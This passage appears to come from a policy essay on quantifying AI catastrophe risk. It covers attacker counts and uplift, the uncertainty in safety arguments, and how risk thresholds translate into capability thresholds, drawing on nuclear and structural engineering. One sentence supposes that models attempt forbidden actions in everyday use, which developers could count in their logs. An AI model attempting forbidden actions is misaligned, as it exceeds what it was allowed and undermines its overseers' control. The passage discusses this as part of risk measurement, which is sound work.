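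Suppose that one expert, ten people with some training and 100 novices try to make a dangerous virus each year. A model raises the chance of success from 5% to 6% for the expert, from 0.1% to 1% for each person with some training, and from zero to 0.01% for each novice. The expected number of successes rises by 0.11 a year, and more than four-fifths of the increase comes from the people with some training. If there were one such person instead of ten, the evaluators' results would be the same, but the increase would be about 0.03.

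No single organisation has the information to draw this curve. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are, their abilities and motives, and society's weak points. A government could supply a range of curves for every developer to use, much as seismologists do for reactor owners. Developers would then no longer have to choose the number of attackers, the input they know least about.

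An attack curve would be less stable than an earthquake curve because attackers and defenders adapt. Criminals take up tools that work, so each new model could change the number of attempted attacks, whereas a reactor's weakness does not affect how often earthquakes occur.

The available records also differ between dangers. In cybercrime, analysts could extrapolate from common attacks to rare ones. Suppose 500 attacks a year cost more than $10 million each, and attacks become 20 times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage. About 1.25 attacks a year would then cost more than $1 billion. If attacks became only ten times rarer at each step, the figure would be 5, and if 40 times rarer, about 0.3. Better records of medium-sized attacks could narrow this 16-fold range. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for similar reasons.

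Biology has no comparable series of small engineered epidemics to extrapolate from. Loss of control may involve no human attackers to count, so the closest counterpart would be how often models attempt forbidden actions in everyday use and how serious those actions are. Developers could count these attempts in their logs, but outside evaluators could check the count only with the kind of deep access METR has asked for.

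### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

Calculating the total probability of a catastrophe requires a complete list of what could happen, and nobody can write one for AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this a deeper problem than missing data. A regulator reviewing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage is, how to detect it and how serious it is. Many harms AI could cause have never happened, and analysts may not have imagined them. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones the Lucretius problem.

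They still want analysts to estimate probabilities. Their model is American terrorism insurance, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind speed and direction. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and underwriters working independently would estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process would gradually identify dangers that nobody had imagined. It could also temper excessive pessimism, because underwriters would give little weight to a scenario that proved implausible once it was described in detail.

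The teams will leave some dangers off the list however often they repeat the exercise. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because developers set them for pathways they have already thought of. So did NASA's margin for the O-rings. A margin helps with unimagined dangers only if it concerns an ability that many of them would require, such as working independently for long periods, rather than performance on one virology task. A model that cannot work independently for more than a few hours is unlikely to carry out any long and complicated plan, including one that nobody has foreseen.

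Another objection is false precision, which Ziosi and colleagues consider a particular problem when people compare different kinds of risk or decide where to spend resources. Margins are also least useful for those decisions. Analysts can reduce the problem by checking whether the same option is best across the whole range of estimates. Planners for climate and disaster risk use robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures. If one safeguard would prevent 20 to 60 deaths a year and an equally expensive one would prevent 2 to 10, the first is better anywhere in those ranges. If the second would instead prevent 10 to 100, the estimates don't settle the choice, and comparing only their averages would hide that uncertainty.

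Critics also object that most of the numbers come from expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues add that a company with a model to release has an incentive to produce low estimates, and that uncertain inputs make it easy to give a convenient answer "an added veneer of plausibility". As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate the separate stages of an attack, so that it is harder for any one person to steer the total. Most capability limits also rest on judgement, often with less of the reasoning shown, so this objection gives little reason to prefer margins.

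### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have raised a problem that affects very small estimates even when the arithmetic is correct. An estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the probability it gives. If f is the chance of a flaw, r is the risk if there is one, and e is the original estimate, then

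Overall risk = f × r + (1 − f) × e

Suppose analysts estimate a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong and a 1 in 100 risk if it is. The overall risk is

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.000011

This is about 1 in 90,000, or 11 times the original estimate. Refining the estimate to 1 in a billion would lower the overall risk only to about 1 in 100,000, because nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

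By this calculation, anyone who claims a tiny risk needs to be very confident in their reasoning. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was the right fallback for the space shuttle, NASA's managers would have had to be at least 99.9% sure of their reasoning to defend their figure of 1 in 100,000.

Margins have the same problem. Suppose a sound margin would rule out the catastrophe entirely, so that e is zero. With the same values for f and r, the overall risk is still 1 in 100,000. A developer who reports only a margin avoids publishing an implausibly small number, but the argument for the margin could still be flawed. Even someone who is 99% sure of each of the four factual premises has about a 4% chance of being wrong about at least one. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 when a premise is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,500.

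A margin argument needs fewer inputs than a full PRA, so it may have fewer places for mistakes. But it can also leave out more, as the margin-based model of Surry left out Surry's diesel generators. Analysts have to judge case by case which method is more error-prone, ideally from a record of how similar arguments have turned out. JASON's reviewers estimated that 2% of American nuclear tests had surprised their planners. If safety arguments for AI failed at that rate, with the same 1 in 100 risk after a failure, the overall risk would be at least 1 in 5,000, whatever the margin or estimate.

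The values of f and r are guesses too, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a precise estimate of risk. It also shows why a second, independent safeguard is valuable. If the arguments for two safeguards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But if one in ten flaws affects both arguments, for instance because both overlook the same kind of attacker, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

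### Safety factors and probabilistic design

Structural engineers argued over the same choice long before AI developers faced it. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* proposed replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure. Loads and strengths both vary, so the ratio of strength to load varies too, and a single safety factor describes only the middle of that ratio's distribution. Two beams can have the same typical ratio while one fails far more often because its distribution has a different tail, as in the nuclear weapons examples.

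*Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) combined the two approaches. A designer would choose an allowable risk and apply an uncertainty factor to cover incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. The safety factor would then protect only against what the probability calculation may have missed.

Doorn and Hansson also regard the methods as complementary, since in most applications uncertainties prevent PRA from giving an objective probability of failure. PRA can still help set priorities, because an error that makes an absolute estimate badly wrong can leave a ranking unchanged. If an analyst overestimates the number of attackers tenfold, every estimate of harm will be ten times too high, but a safeguard that stops half the attacks will still rank above one that stops a quarter.

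Engineers can make a system safer against dangers that can't be given meaningful probabilities. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes coping with such dangers as one purpose of designing for safety. An AI developer can isolate a model from the internet during tests without first estimating how likely the model is to attack another company. The case for isolation is strong when it has few drawbacks, and becomes harder to judge as the drawbacks grow.

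Nuclear engineers can now calculate a margin and a probability together. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, simulated a leak from a broken cooling pipe in a typical pressurised-water reactor. They varied the size of the break, the timing of the response and the pumps available, and recorded how hot the metal around the fuel became:

| Emergency pumps available | Share of cases | Chance of staying below the temperature limit |
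|---|---|---|
| Two high-pressure sets | 95.84% | 100% in the simulations |
| One high-pressure set | 4.04% | 100% in the simulations |
| Two low-pressure sets only | 0.12% | 83% |
| All cases | 100% | 99.98% |

The overall probability is reassuring, but it would hide that the reactor exceeds the limit one time in six when only the low-pressure pumps work. A margin for that situation alone would not show how rare the situation is. Yu and colleagues also calculate the average distance from the limit in the cases that stay below it.

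The probabilities Yu and colleagues calculated still depend on a cautious temperature limit. Analysts of such accidents normally use 1,200°C, but the simulation was too coarse to show local hot spots, so they used 600°C. This lower limit gave them a safety allowance where their model was weak, and they used probabilities where they had data. The results assume that a pipe has already broken, so estimating the yearly risk would also require the frequency of breaks.

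The two methods are compatible because, as Clausen and Cantwell argue, a safety factor rule does not define what makes a decision right. People use such rules because they are simple and some decisions must be made quickly. A company could therefore accept that a release is justified only if the risk to society is low enough, and still use a capability threshold to decide on each model.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

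Koessler and colleagues propose this kind of combination. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, starting with a few important scenarios. From these risk models, they work out the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test each new model against it.

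American nuclear regulation provides a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals to help judge whether plants in general need new requirements, whereas most other industries compare each activity's estimated risk directly with a limit.

The formula for added harm shows how the conversion could work. Let R be the largest acceptable number of additional successful attacks a year, N the number of attempts and q the chance of success without AI. An uplift of u adds (u − 1) × N × q successes, so the highest acceptable uplift is

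u = 1 + R / (N × q)

Suppose R is 1 in 1,000, five groups attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The capability threshold is then an uplift of 3. With 50 groups it would be 1.2, and with one group every two years it would be 21.

Because R is an absolute number, the formula permits less uplift where successful attacks are already more common. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to work this way, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also argue that a shared unit would help companies protect consistently against different dangers. Without one, a company might set its biological threshold at a much higher level of risk than its cyber threshold without noticing. Fixing R in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that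 the risk was acceptable.

Choosing R is partly a moral decision, and regulators differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The period covered also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's planning but could leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

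Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, not determine them mechanically. A company could keep a threshold that its estimates suggest is too high if the model's benefits are substantial or if it has good reason to distrust the estimates. It should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. This flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it restores some of the discretion that a fixed R was meant to remove. A rule requiring a company to notify its board or a regulator whenever an estimate exceeds the risk threshold could limit that discretion. Koessler and colleagues suggest this rule for decisions about individual models, and a regulator could also apply it when a company sets its capability thresholds.

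### How others have used the proposal

Gekker and colleagues explicitly agree with Koessler and colleagues that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. They want people to argue about a threshold while designing the tests, before a model's results are at stake. A good threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the danger, and let experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's definition of Critical falls short on the last requirement because it doesn't specify what "many" means. Gekker and colleagues are less committed than Koessler and colleagues to starting from a risk threshold, and they also allow a company to set its limit by comparison with what attackers can already do.

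Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise uses an analysis of possible attacks to choose capability thresholds. Google DeepMind expects the thresholds to change as society adapts to more capable AI. In the formula, better defences would lower q and raise the permitted uplift, while an influx of attackers would lower the permitted uplift. A threshold could therefore become wrong if a company never revises it, even if the original estimate was sound.

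Raman and colleagues also draw on the proposal, and add that a risk threshold should be so specific that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Companies have not yet put this into practice. Stelling and colleagues describe one framework in which the capability threshold "acts as a pseudo risk tolerance", standing in for a decision about acceptable risk that the company has not stated. Anthropic's unpublished calculation of its uplift limits came closer to the proposal.

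The proposal has not produced a common standard either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative and widely accepted set of thresholds, although governments set out to identify them at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It recommends assessing the threat landscape and the impact of attacks as well as capabilities. It also proposes using Bayesian networks, which link the causes of an event in a diagram and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Estimates of attackers and damage would then have a larger, continuing role than they do when a company uses them once to set a capability threshold.

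### Whether the estimate has gone away

Under this proposal, a company can judge a new model without making a new estimate of risk, but its decision still depends on the earlier estimate used to set the threshold. In the example, raising the number of attempts from 5 to 50 lowered the permitted uplift from 3 to 1.2, which could reverse a decision without any change in the model or its test results.

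Moving it can still be worthwhile because analysts have more time before a model is ready, a government can contribute intelligence that the company lacks, and nobody yet knows which answer would suit a particular release. The NRC's fixed factor for new reactor designs likewise lets a manufacturer show a margin before anyone has chosen a site.

A margin replaces an estimate more fully when every credible estimate would lead to the same decision. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from one every two years to 50 a year, the permitted uplift lies between 1.2 and 21. Whichever figure is right, a model that certainly gives less than 1.2 is acceptable and one that gives more than 21 needs safeguards. The company only needs to know that the true number of attempts falls within the range. For a model with an uplift of 2.5, the decision depends on where in the range that number falls.

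The laboratory trial with novices could not have shown that a model's uplift was below the limit of 1.2, because its interval for uplift on a typical task extended to 2.62. A company in that position could run a much larger trial or ask a government for better evidence about attackers. If that evidence showed that no more than five groups a year attempt an attack, the limit would rise to 3. The existing trial would then be enough, provided uplift over the whole attack was no greater than uplift on a typical task.
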